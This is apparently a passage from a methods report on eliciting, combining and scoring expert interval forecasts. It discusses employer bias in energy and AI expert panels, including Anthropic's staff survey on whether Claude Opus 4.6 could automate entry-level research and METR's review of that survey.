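*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines reputation, contests and bias in a single model. A biased forecaster gains from a higher or lower forecast whatever the truth is, and a shared employer or funder is most likely to create this kind of incentive.

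### Evidence from energy experts

If an employer's interests affect how sure people sound, experts at companies should give different intervals from experts at universities. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017) looked for such differences in 16 earlier studies, in which 169 experts had estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. They measured each expert's 80% range as a proportion of the middle estimate.

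Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than private-sector experts did, after adjustment for the technology, the survey format, the expert's region and the assumed research funding. Government and other public-sector experts also gave wider ranges than private-sector experts, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

The details only weakly support the conclusion that companies make their experts overconfident. The academic difference came mostly from nuclear power, and there was hardly any for solar power. Academics also gave lower best-case costs than people in industry for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels. A company that wants to make its technology look cheap would push its experts' estimates below those of academics, which fits the results for biofuels but not for nuclear power or carbon capture.

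Nemet and colleagues suggest that people in different jobs see different things. Solar companies in the United States and Europe had built many installations in recent decades, while nuclear companies there had built few plants. The paper is also inconsistent about nuclear academics, because their ranges are wider in the main results but a later passage describes them as less uncertain than industry experts. Wider ranges are better only if the others were too narrow, and since all the estimates are for 2030, nobody can yet say which group is better calibrated.

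The width of the ranges differed more by survey format than by affiliation. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those of experts who answered online or by mail, mainly because they gave lower best-case costs. The interview may not have caused this, since experts who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded. Still, an organiser worried about narrow intervals may gain more by interviewing experts than by replacing company staff with academics.

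### Who gains from which answer about AI

Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to sit on a panel has some stake in the answers, and many could gain from an estimate that is too high or too low.

| Group | Possible gain from a low estimate of capability | Possible gain from a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | No new safeguards or delay to a release | Investment, customers and prestige |
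| Outside evaluators | Goodwill from developers whose models they need to test | More demand for evaluations |
| AI safety researchers | Evidence that existing safeguards are enough | Funding and attention for the risks they study |
| Critics of AI hype | Support for what they have said in public | An audience for warnings about harm |
| Vendors | Customers who aren't afraid to adopt AI | Sales of AI tools, or of protection against them |

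We can't infer from the table which way a particular person leans, or whether they lean at all. A developer's sales and safety departments may want opposite answers, and an employee may care more about being right than about what either department wants. A shared incentive is a reason to check for bias, but to demonstrate bias an organiser would need true values, or at least a comparison with people who had the same evidence and a different stake.

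### Developers' surveys of their own staff

Some of the most consequential expert estimates of AI capability come from the developer's own employees. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about several of its Claude models. The contents pages of its system cards, which report its tests of new models, list such surveys for Claude 4 in May 2025 and later for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic relied more than usual on its employee survey to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. The model had reached most of the limits below which the company's automated tests could rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of them believed that the model could replace such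 a researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey questions, which Anthropic had shown to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The crucial question asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The answer that implied the least risk was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have correctly reported that none of them thought the model was likely to qualify.

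Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

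A follow-up like this can bias the result even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that two of the five had misread the threshold as easier than it was, that two of the other eleven had misread it as harder, and that all four would have answered differently if they had understood it. The mistakes cancel, so the original count of five is correct. If the company contacts only the five, it corrects their two mistakes but not the other two, and the count falls to three. The company could have avoided this by asking all 16 people to confirm their answers, or by contacting a random selection from both groups.

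METR called the follow-up a minor issue and saw no sign that it had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had only read summaries of the conversations. It also noted that employees could tell from the survey's title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether a higher safety level applied, and that a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". These could have encouraged low answers. METR was more concerned about whether people can judge such things at all, because its earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of survey answers about how AI affects people's own work.

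Several facts count against the suspicion that employees gave the convenient answer. Anthropic had less to gain from a "no" than it seems, because crossing the threshold would have required only a level of security that was already in place and a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were acceptable. The company had already promised a report meeting that standard whatever the survey found. The estimates of how much the model raised productivity also weren't cautious, ranging from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted in lifearchitect's newsletter *Special edition* (2026). In other research on its own workforce, Anthropic reported that engineers got much more done, but also that some worried about losing technical skill. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for this model, though it considered the evidence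 in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

So the survey's conclusion was probably right, but its design couldn't have shown that. All 16 respondents worked for the same company and presumably had much of the same information about how the model performed at work. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 1.9 independent experts. Hanea and colleagues also advise that the analyst and the facilitator should have no stake in the decision. Anthropic wrote the questions, chose the respondents, followed up on the answers and made the decision, although a separate internal team reviewed the assessment.

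METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording, and either adding a "very unlikely" (below 1%) option or letting respondents enter any percentage. An organiser could also replace the threshold with a quantity, so that the four-step question applies. For example, the organiser could ask, "Of the next 50 tasks that managers assign to entry-level researchers, how many would the model complete to the manager's satisfaction without help?" The company could then give the model those tasks and count how many it completes to that standard.

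The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey, but he agreed with the release and thought that other developers' systems were worse. Outsiders could raise these objections partly because Anthropic published the result and showed METR the questions. By July 2026, Anthropic's published reasoning gave outsiders much less to examine than a survey question with 16 answers. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the section on automated research doesn't report a staff survey. Anthropic instead relies mainly on its own impression that the model, which staff had used extensively in their daily work, wasn't close to replacing its researchers and engineers. It also cites internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but says that it publishes only a limited amount about them "for competitive reasons".

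### Changing who is on the panel

The obvious remedy is to invite people with different stakes. Nemet and colleagues recommend mixed panels for energy, and warn against choosing only the kinds of experts who give wide ranges. Mixing reduces the average bias if the biases point in different directions, but the result depends on how many people come from each group. Suppose insiders guess 10 points too low and critics 15 points too high. A panel of six insiders and three critics would be 1.7 points too low on average, while a panel of eight insiders and one critic would be 7.2 points too low. An organiser who doesn't know the size of the biases can't choose the right mixture, and one who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing whom to invite.

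It is better to collect and report the estimates separately by affiliation before pooling them. If developers' staff say 20% and outside evaluators say 45%, the average of 32.5% may be nobody's opinion, so the reader should see both numbers. Separate figures also show how much the pooled estimate would change with a different mix of members.

An organiser can't tell from the gap between insiders and outsiders alone what caused it, though. Two groups in the Cybench pilot finished 25 points apart on one task even though the organisers hadn't divided them by affiliation. An organiser can give outsiders the insiders' evidence and ask again, although developers may refuse to share it. If the gap closes, the cause was probably a difference in information. If it remains, the groups may have different incentives or training, or the insiders may know things from daily use that they can't easily write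 down.

Disclosure takes little effort and is worth requiring from everyone, including critics and evaluators. Each expert can state their employer, funders, shares and any public prediction that the answer could prove wrong. But disclosure doesn't change the estimate. Readers who learn that an expert owns shares still don't know whether to raise the estimate, lower it or leave it alone, and they may unfairly dismiss an expert who was right.

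### Changing what an honest answer costs

Employees may answer more freely if their employer can't see who said what. An outside organisation could collect the answers, contact all the respondents if something is unclear, and give the company only group results. With 16 respondents, some people would be recognisable from their written reasons, so the collector should edit or withhold those. Anonymity protects employees from an angry manager, but they still own shares in the company and want it to do well.

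Test questions can reveal a shared bias if the same incentive applies to them. Hanea and colleagues advise that test questions should match the main questions in format and in the kind of thinking they require. An employee has no reason to shade a weather forecast, so a good record on such forecasts is weak evidence of how she will answer when her company has something to lose. A better test would be to ask staff and outsiders about upcoming results for the company's own models and for its rivals'. If the staff's intervals are too low only for their own models, an incentive becomes a more plausible explanation than ignorance.

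With the 10-point shift from the earlier example, 20 test questions would produce about eight misses, nearly all with the true value above the interval. If misses were independent and equally likely on either side, all eight would fall on the same side less than 1% of the time. But misses that share a cause aren't independent, so the test questions need to be as varied as those used for outcome feedback. Experts who recognise the test questions could answer them honestly and shade only their other estimates. Mixing both kinds of question in one form makes that harder.

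Paying experts for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe. Each person's payment should depend on their own answers, using a rule such as the interval score, because a single prize for the best forecaster would create a winner-take-all contest in which people exaggerate. But other incentives can be larger than the payment. An employee with $500,000 in company shares gains $5,000 when their price rises by 1%, which is more than most panels could pay her. She may doubt that her answer will affect the price, but her manager's opinion of her could be worth even more. The organiser also can't pay for accuracy until the answer is known.

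### Paying for honesty when nobody will learn the answer

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to score answers that can't be checked. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Respondents earn points for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, and for predicting the shares accurately.

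Suppose an organiser asks 200 researchers whether a certain model would raise criminal groups' success rate by more than ten percentage points. Thirty per cent say yes, but the typical prediction was that 15% would. "Yes" therefore scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or 0.69. Seventy per cent say no, against a predicted 85%, so "no" scores the logarithm of 70/85, or −0.19, which is lower even though most of the researchers chose it.

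This rewards honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. A researcher who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more "yes" answers than a researcher who believes it is no. She therefore thinks "yes" is likely to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to earn most by saying what she thinks.

Prelec's proof requires a large group and specific assumptions about how people infer others' opinions from their own. In a panel of nine experts, one changed answer moves the share choosing an option by 11 percentage points. The proof also shows only that honesty is the best reply when everyone else is honest, so it gives no assurance to employees who expect all their colleagues to shade their answers. The method needs fixed options, so the organiser would have to replace the four-step form with questions such as "Is your highest plausible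 value above 50%?" Because the method rewards people for reporting what they believe, it can't correct an expert who sincerely believes what her employer would like to be true.

### Keeping the insiders

Excluding everyone with a stake from a panel on AI would remove the people who know the models best. Developers' staff use the models for weeks before release and see failures that never appear in benchmark scores, so even a biased employee's estimates can easily be more accurate than an impartial outsider's.

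Suppose an insider's own errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and her employer's interests shift her answer by another 5, while an outsider has no such bias but errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The insider's typical error is 7.1 points, less than half the outsider's. Averaging nine outsiders with independent errors reduces their typical error to 5.0, slightly below the 5.3 for nine insiders, because averaging doesn't remove the insiders' shared shift. But if the outsiders all rely on the same public reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their typical error is 8.1, higher than the insiders'. The choice therefore depends on how large the bias is and how independent the outsiders are, and an organiser usually knows neither.

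A sensible compromise is for insiders to explain their evidence, answer questions and give estimates that the organiser reports separately, while people without a stake in the developer give their own estimates. METR's review came close to this. Anthropic supplied unpublished material and answered questions, and METR reached its own conclusion about the risk. But METR depended on Anthropic's summaries for some of the evidence, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

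## Combining the experts' intervals

After the second round, the analyst has a set of private intervals and usually has to combine them into one, or into one for insiders and one for outsiders. No combining rule removes a bias that the whole group shares. But the choice of rule can double the width of the combined interval, so the organiser should choose the rule before seeing any answers.

### Converting to one confidence level

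Experts who answer the four-step question state different levels of confidence, so the analyst first converts their intervals to a common level, usually with a linear rule. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *s* is the stated confidence and *t* is the target, the new limits are:

- lower limit: *b* − (*b* − *a*)*t*/*s*
- upper limit: *b* + (*c* − *b*)*t*/*s*

The expert who gave 40%, 55% and 65% for a benchmark score stated 60% confidence. For a target of 80%, *t*/*s* is 4/3, so her interval extends 4/3 as far from her best guess on each side. The distance below grows from 15 points to 20 and the distance above from 10 to 13.3, which gives an 80% interval from 35% to 68.3%.

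Anyone can check this by hand, but the rule widens the interval in proportion to the confidence, so she would reach 100% confidence at 30 to 71.7 and would have to consider a score of 72 impossible. Most people's probabilities fall more gradually as scores get further from their best guess. If hers follow a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the right multiplier is 1.52 instead of 1.33, and her 80% interval runs from 32.2 to 70.2.

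The rule also shrinks intervals too little. Going from 95% to 80% confidence, it keeps 84% of the width, while a normal distribution would keep 65%. As a result, experts who stated less confidence than the target look surer than they are, and those who stated more look less sure. These errors grow with the distance between *s* and *t*, which is a reason to choose a target close to the confidence most of the panel stated.

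A worse problem appears when an estimate is close to the maximum score. Another expert gives a lowest value of 80, a best guess of 90 and a highest value of 98, with 50% confidence. Rescaling the interval to 80% confidence raises its upper limit to 90 + 8 × 80/50 = 102.8, on a test with a maximum score of 100.

If the analyst cuts the interval off at 100, its confidence level changes. An 80% interval meant to leave 10% of the probability on each side would then hold 90%, because nothing can lie above 100.

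A better solution is to rescale on the logit scale, which turns a percentage *p* into ln(*p*/(100 − *p*)) and has no upper or lower limit. Converted back to percentages, the expert's interval is 71.1 to 99.3. Amounts that can't be negative, such as damage in dollars, can be rescaled using logarithms. An expert who gives $0.2 million, $1 million and $5 million with 50% confidence would get a lower limit of minus $280,000 from the linear rule. The log scale gives an interval of $76,000 to $13.1 million.

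Neither scale can handle an answer exactly on the boundary, because zero has no logarithm. Analysts often replace such answers with a tiny number, but this can affect the results. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues returned to the Great Barrier Reef study and replaced lower limits of zero with 0.00001, because their method needed distinct percentiles. The true value was zero on two questions, so intervals that had started at zero now narrowly missed it. When they changed those two true values to 0.000011, the typical hit rate of most of their combined 90% intervals rose from 85% to 90%.

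The analyst can also fit a probability distribution with the correct boundaries to each expert's numbers and read off an interval at any confidence level. But the analyst then chooses the distribution's shape, and Hanea and Nane (2021) warn in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a fitted curve adds information the expert didn't give and might not agree with.

### Four rules applied to one panel

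Here is an invented panel of four experts who have estimated a benchmark score. Their intervals are already at 80% confidence, and expert D is an outlier.

| Expert | Lower limit | Best guess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 55 | 68 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 42 | 54 | 66 |
| D | 75 | 85 | 94 |

Four common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Lower limit | Middle | Upper limit | Width |
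|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the limits | 48 | 61 | 72 | 24 |
| Take the median of each limit | 41 | 54.5 | 67 | 26 |
| Average the distributions | 40 | 57 | 89 | 49 |
| Take the widest limits | 35 | none | 94 | 59 |

The third rule needs a full distribution for each expert. The analyst puts 10% of the probability below the lower limit, 40% between each limit and the best guess, and 10% above the upper limit. For each possible score, the analyst then averages the four experts' probabilities that the true score is below it. The combined interval runs from the score where this average reaches 10% to the score where it reaches 90%. The figures in the table come from spreading each portion of probability evenly and extending the tails slightly beyond the panel's lowest and highest limits, as in Cooke's Classical Model. Using bell curves instead would give a combined interval of 41 to 87.

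In this example, averaging the limits gives an interval that excludes 45, which A, B and C all included, and includes 70, which none of the experts did. Using the medians instead gives D's interval almost no influence. That is sensible if D misread the question, but it loses important information if D knows something the others don't.

D's interval is the narrowest of the four, though an outlier would ideally give a wide one. In their nine-expert cyber study, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider intervals when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for being far from their colleagues and others hardly did.

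### Why the widths differ so much

When the experts' lower and upper limits are averaged separately, the width of the combined interval is the average of the individual widths, here (33 + 20 + 24 + 19)/4 = 24 points. This width doesn't reflect how much the experts disagree about where the interval should lie. If D's interval moved down to 45–64, in line with the others, the combined interval would still be 24 points wide.

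When the analyst averages the distributions, the disagreement stays in:

> variance of the combined distribution = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

If each expert's distribution is roughly a bell curve around the best guess, the first term for this panel is about 92 and the second about 196. About two thirds of the combined variance therefore comes from disagreement among the experts, mostly between D and the others.

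Researchers dispute whether that disagreement belongs in the result. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods produce the same mean, but that averaging quantiles, which includes averaging the interval limits, always produces the lower variance. Using professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, the paper argues that the sharper forecast can be better. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also note that averaged distributions can be too spread out. This makes sense if every expert is well calibrated, because each interval already allows for what that expert doesn't know, and adding the disagreement counts some of that uncertainty twice.

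But most experts are overconfident, so the extra width from averaging their distributions instead of their quantiles helps. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on test questions from 49 expert panels. He tested whether the true values fell where the combined distributions implied they should. At the 5% level, averaged quantiles failed this test for 28 panels, while equally weighted averages of the distributions failed for two.

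The reef data, which come from four-step answers, show a similar result. Hemming and colleagues used the second-round answers of 58 people in eight groups to 13 questions. When they averaged the limits, a typical group's 90% intervals contained 77% of the true values. Averaging the distributions raised this to 85%, which is only about one more question per group. It also widened the intervals from 25% to about 42% of the range of everyone's answers.

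### How overconfident the panel is

A reanalysis of three earlier experiments shows that the best rule depends on how overconfident people are. The researchers put participants into random groups of different sizes, combined their intervals by several rules and counted how often the combined interval contained the true value. They also tried a compromise that takes the first quartile of the lower limits and the third quartile of the upper limits. For the invented panel, this quartile rule gives about 39 to 75.

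In the first data set, German bank traders and finance students gave 90% intervals that contained the truth only 33% of the time on general knowledge questions and 22% on economics and finance. Combining the intervals by taking the average or median of their limits left the hit rate far below 90%, however large the group was. Using the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit raised it to almost 100%, but the intervals became enormous. The quartile rule did much better than averaging, and groups of four gained nearly as much from it as larger groups.

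The second data set came from Soll and Klayman's students in Chicago, who gave 80% intervals. Averages and medians never had a hit rate above 65%, while the quartile rule reached 81.5% in groups of eight. The third data set was Budescu and Du's stock price forecasts, where individual 90% intervals already had a hit rate of 82%. The quartile rule overshot 90%, and the median worked best.

None of these people had discussed the questions with their groups. After an IDEA discussion, the experts' limits will usually be closer together, so the quartile rule will probably widen the combined interval less. To choose between the rules on this evidence, an analyst also has to know how overconfident the panel is, and can learn that only from test questions.

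### Weighting experts by their results

Analysts can also use test questions to identify which experts deserve more weight. In the Classical Model, experts usually answer 10 to 15 of these questions, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions. Each expert then gets a calibration score *C*, which measures how well the true values fit the stated percentiles, and an information score *I*, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, but anyone whose *C* is below a cutoff gets zero weight. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions.

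With a cutoff of 0.05, three experts might score as follows:

| Expert | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Second | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 23% |
| Third | 0.004 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0% |

The third expert has the most concentrated distributions and no influence on the average. This happens often, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores do. Hanea and Nane examined 322 experts from older studies and found that 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. The optimised form of the model uses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions, and one expert can end up with all the weight. If that expert were D, the invented panel's answer would be 75 to 94. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still contribute, because they help to set the range over which everyone's distribution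 extends.

To use four-step answers, Hemming and colleagues converted the intervals to 90% confidence, treated the best guess as the median and put 5% of the probability beyond each limit. The experts never stated these assumptions, so the organiser should explain them beforehand. In the reef data, performance weights gave about the same hit rates as equal weights, with intervals narrower by about 10% of the range of answers. They didn't reliably improve best guesses, and with optimised weights some groups did worse than their typical member. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

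They also judged the weights on the same 13 questions that had set them, which favours the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the questions that set them. Robert Clemen had earlier tested performance weights on questions that played no part in setting them, by leaving out one question at a time in 14 studies. They beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng's work on up to 40 studies showed that performance weights did worse outside the questions that set them.

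Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But the score multiplies calibration by information. Performance weights had about twice the information of equal weights and only about 75% of the calibration score.

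So the dispute is partly about what counts as better. Someone who needs a narrow range may accept that trade-off, but a regulator who mainly fears a result above the upper limit has good reason to prefer equal weights.

For best guesses rather than intervals, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 58% over an equal average of the experts' medians. The median of the equally weighted distribution, which requires no test questions, improved them by 29%.

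For an AI panel, 15 four-step test questions would add 60 numbers to the form. The questions would probably be about benchmark scores, and performance weights are only useful if skill at estimating those scores carries over to questions about uplift. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Weighting the experts' distributions equally seems the safer default, and an organiser who has suitable test questions can add a second calculation with performance weights.

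### Sampling one expert at a time

In the nine-expert cyber study, Murray and colleagues had to combine several estimates from each expert into a yearly total for ransomware damage. They avoided the linear rule by fitting a distribution to each expert's estimates at the confidence that expert had stated.

Probabilities were modelled with the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and quantities such as the number of criminal groups with the PERT distribution, a type of beta distribution with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The expert's best guess is the most likely value, and a computer searches for the minimum and maximum that put the expert's limits at the right percentiles. The mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6. If the best guess is $1 million in damage, and the fitted minimum and maximum are $0.2 million and $8 million, the mean is about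 $2 million, twice the best guess.

The simulation then repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick one of the nine experts at random, each with the same chance.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get the damage for a year.

The results form a mixture of the nine experts' views, so this is another way of averaging distributions. It also keeps each expert's answers together. If one expert expects 10 criminal groups to cause $1 million of damage each, and another expects 100 groups to cause $10 million each, their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. An analyst who averaged each factor first would multiply 55 groups by $5.5 million and get $302.5 million, because that method combines each expert's group count with the other's damage estimate as well as their own.

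The method assumes that all nine experts are equally good. It also treats the best guess as the most likely value, while Hemming and colleagues treat it as the median, and the four-step question doesn't specify which one experts should give. A beta distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match a best guess and two limits exactly. The PERT distribution gives zero probability to values above its fitted maximum, though an expert who was 70% sure of her interval never gave a maximum.

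The model also draws each factor separately once it has fixed the AI system's capability and picked an expert. If an expert has overestimated criminals' skill, she has probably done so at every step of the attack. Separate draws let some of those errors cancel, so her total looks more certain than it should.

Each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the samples, so one person can have a large effect on the mean. In the human panel's results, more than three quarters of the simulated years had less total damage than the mean. The mean alone would therefore give readers a poor idea of what most of the panel expected.

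### What to publish

The organiser should publish every expert's four numbers from both rounds, under codenames. Other people can then combine the numbers using a different rule and see whether the discussion changed the answers. Hanea and Nane also recommend publishing all the questions, including the test questions.

The report should state how the analyst rescaled the intervals, including the treatment of boundaries and zeros, and then combined them. It should also give the result under at least one alternative rule, preferably one that treats disagreement differently. For the invented panel, the analyst could write, "Averaging the experts' distributions gives an 80% interval of 40 to 89. Averaging their limits gives 48 to 72." If a developer has promised new safeguards for any model that might score 80, the promise would apply under the first rule but not the second.

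## Scoring the intervals, and how forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Once the true values are known, an organiser can start by counting how many of each expert's intervals contain them. However, a panel rarely answers enough questions for the organiser to learn much about any one expert from this count.

### How many questions it takes

With only ten questions, a well-calibrated expert can easily look worse than an overconfident one. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten independent 80% intervals, exactly eight will contain the true value only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer will contain it about 12% of the time. If an overconfident colleague's 80% intervals each have only a 60% chance of containing the true value, eight or more of the ten will still contain it about 17% of the time.

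More questions help, but slowly. This table shows what happens if an organiser calls an expert overconfident whenever the number of hits is at or below a cutoff:

| Questions | Cutoff | Chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated expert | Chance of catching the overconfident colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hits | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 13 hits | 9% | 75% |
| 50 | 34 hits | 3% | 90% |

Fifty four-step questions require 200 numbers, as many as each member of the nine-expert cyber panel gave in a whole round.

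These figures also assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a forecasting survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During those weeks OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, from 55% to 71.7%, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Anyone whose intervals didn't allow for such a model could have missed on both benchmarks for the same reason.

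The formula for correlated experts also applies to correlated questions. If hits on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the questions provide as much information about an expert as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent questions. Adding experts doesn't solve this problem. Nine experts who answer ten questions produce 90 intervals, but there are still only ten true values to check them against, and one surprising year can make the whole panel look poorly calibrated.

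### Scoring the distance as well as the hits

A hit rate treats a miss by one point and a miss by 50 points as the same, and it ignores width. The interval score takes account of both. For an interval from *l* to *u* at confidence level 1 − α:

> score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the true value falls outside the interval adds ten to the score. If the true benchmark score is 72, the expert whose interval came to 35–68.3 after conversion to 80% confidence misses by 3.7 points. Her interval is 33.3 points wide, so she scores 33.3 + 37 = 70.3. A colleague who said 30–75 scores 45, the width of the interval. If the true benchmark score had been 60, both intervals would have contained it and she would have scored better, 33.3 to 45.

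With a penalty of ten, a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting the interval she believes. Raising her upper limit by one point adds one to her score for certain, but avoids ten points of penalty if the truth is above the limit. The change is worth making as long as she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of that. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so she does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side, which is what a central 80% interval means.

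The invented expert in the first section gave ten 60% intervals, and four contained the actual value. At 60% confidence, each point by which the value falls outside the interval adds five to the score, and her average score is 45.5. Her worst miss, by 17 points, contributes 105 to the total of 455, while a miss by three points contributes 40. Moving every interval up by seven points, which matched her hit rate to the stated 60%, would have lowered her average to 36.5. Someone who always gave 0–100 as the 60% interval would average 100.

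Before scoring four-step answers this way, an analyst has to convert all the intervals to one confidence level, because experts choose their own confidence and the penalty is smaller at lower confidence. If an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, her best expected score is about 3.5 standard deviations at 80% confidence and 2.8 at 60%. Lower scores are better, so she could improve hers just by stating lower confidence. Converting the intervals prevents this, but an expert may then score worse because of the conversion rule.

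The score is also in the units of the question, so one answer in dollars could outweigh twenty answers in percentages. The analyst can avoid this by dividing each score by the range of the panel's answers, or by using logarithms for amounts such as damage. The score doesn't depend on the best guess, so the analyst has to measure the best guess's error separately.

### Cooke's two scores

Calibration is one of the two scores in Cooke's Classical Model. For each question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four ranges. Across all the questions, these ranges should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many true values fell into each range. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get counts at least this far from the expected ones by chance.

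The expert in Hemming's example has a calibration score of about 0.003 because every guess was too high, even though the hit rate matched the stated confidence. A well-calibrated expert would produce a pattern this bad by chance only about three times in a thousand.

Because the calibration score is a probability of this kind, it depends on the number of questions. The same pattern over 20 questions would give a score of about 0.000004, even though the expert is no worse at judging uncertainty. An analyst therefore shouldn't compare calibration scores from tests of different lengths, and a low score on a long test may come from a fairly small flaw in the expert's judgment.

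The information score compares an expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over a range covering the whole panel's answers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Because the calculation uses shares of the range, the score is the same whether answers are in dollars or millions of dollars. The score doesn't depend on the true value, so an expert can be very informative and completely wrong, which is why Cooke multiplies it by calibration.

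Neither of Cooke's scores reflects how far outside the limits a true value fell. For a regulator, a result one point above the upper limit is very different from a result 40 points above it. The interval score is therefore the better choice when large misses matter most.

### What an analyst can check without the truth

All these scores need true values, which the nine-expert cyber study didn't have. Murray and colleagues instead used each expert's rank correlation between interval width and distance from the group's average. The mean correlation across experts was 0.38.

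The idea comes from philosophical work on disagreement between peers. If nine people have the same information and one reaches an unusual answer, that person has some reason to doubt it and should give a wider interval. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts with low correlations may be systematically over- or underconfident, but they add that the measure doesn't assess calibration against the truth and that the whole group might be far from the true value.

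For example, suppose the group's average estimate of a success rate is 50% and the true rate is 80%. An expert who says 78%, with an interval from 74% to 82%, is accurate and justifiably confident, but her answer lowers her correlation. A colleague who says 50%, with an interval from 48% to 52%, scores well on the same measure despite being wrong by 30 points.

The correlation also can't show that an expert makes every interval too narrow, because it uses only the order of the widths. If she made every interval ten times narrower, her correlation would stay the same. It doesn't use her stated confidence either, so it treats 20-point intervals at 50% and 95% confidence as equally uncertain. An expert's correlation may be high just because hard questions make everyone give wider intervals and disagree more.

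So the measure tests consistency with the group, assuming the group's average is a good guide. It can still help find people to talk to before the second round, such as an expert who is very sure of an estimate far from everyone else's.

Intervals can also be checked without knowing the true values or trusting the group's average. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked for a 90% interval on the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it turns out to be.

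An analyst can calculate this ceiling on the hit rate for any panel by finding the value that the most intervals contain. In the invented panel of four from the previous section, any score from 42 to 60 lies in three of the four 80% intervals, so the hit rate can't be higher than 75%. A low ceiling on one question is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even calibrated experts will sometimes disagree. But if the average ceiling over many questions is well below the average stated confidence, the panel as a whole must be overconfident on those questions. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all of his questions. A high ceiling doesn't show that a panel is calibrated, because a panel whose members all give the same narrow, wrong interval has a ceiling of 100%.

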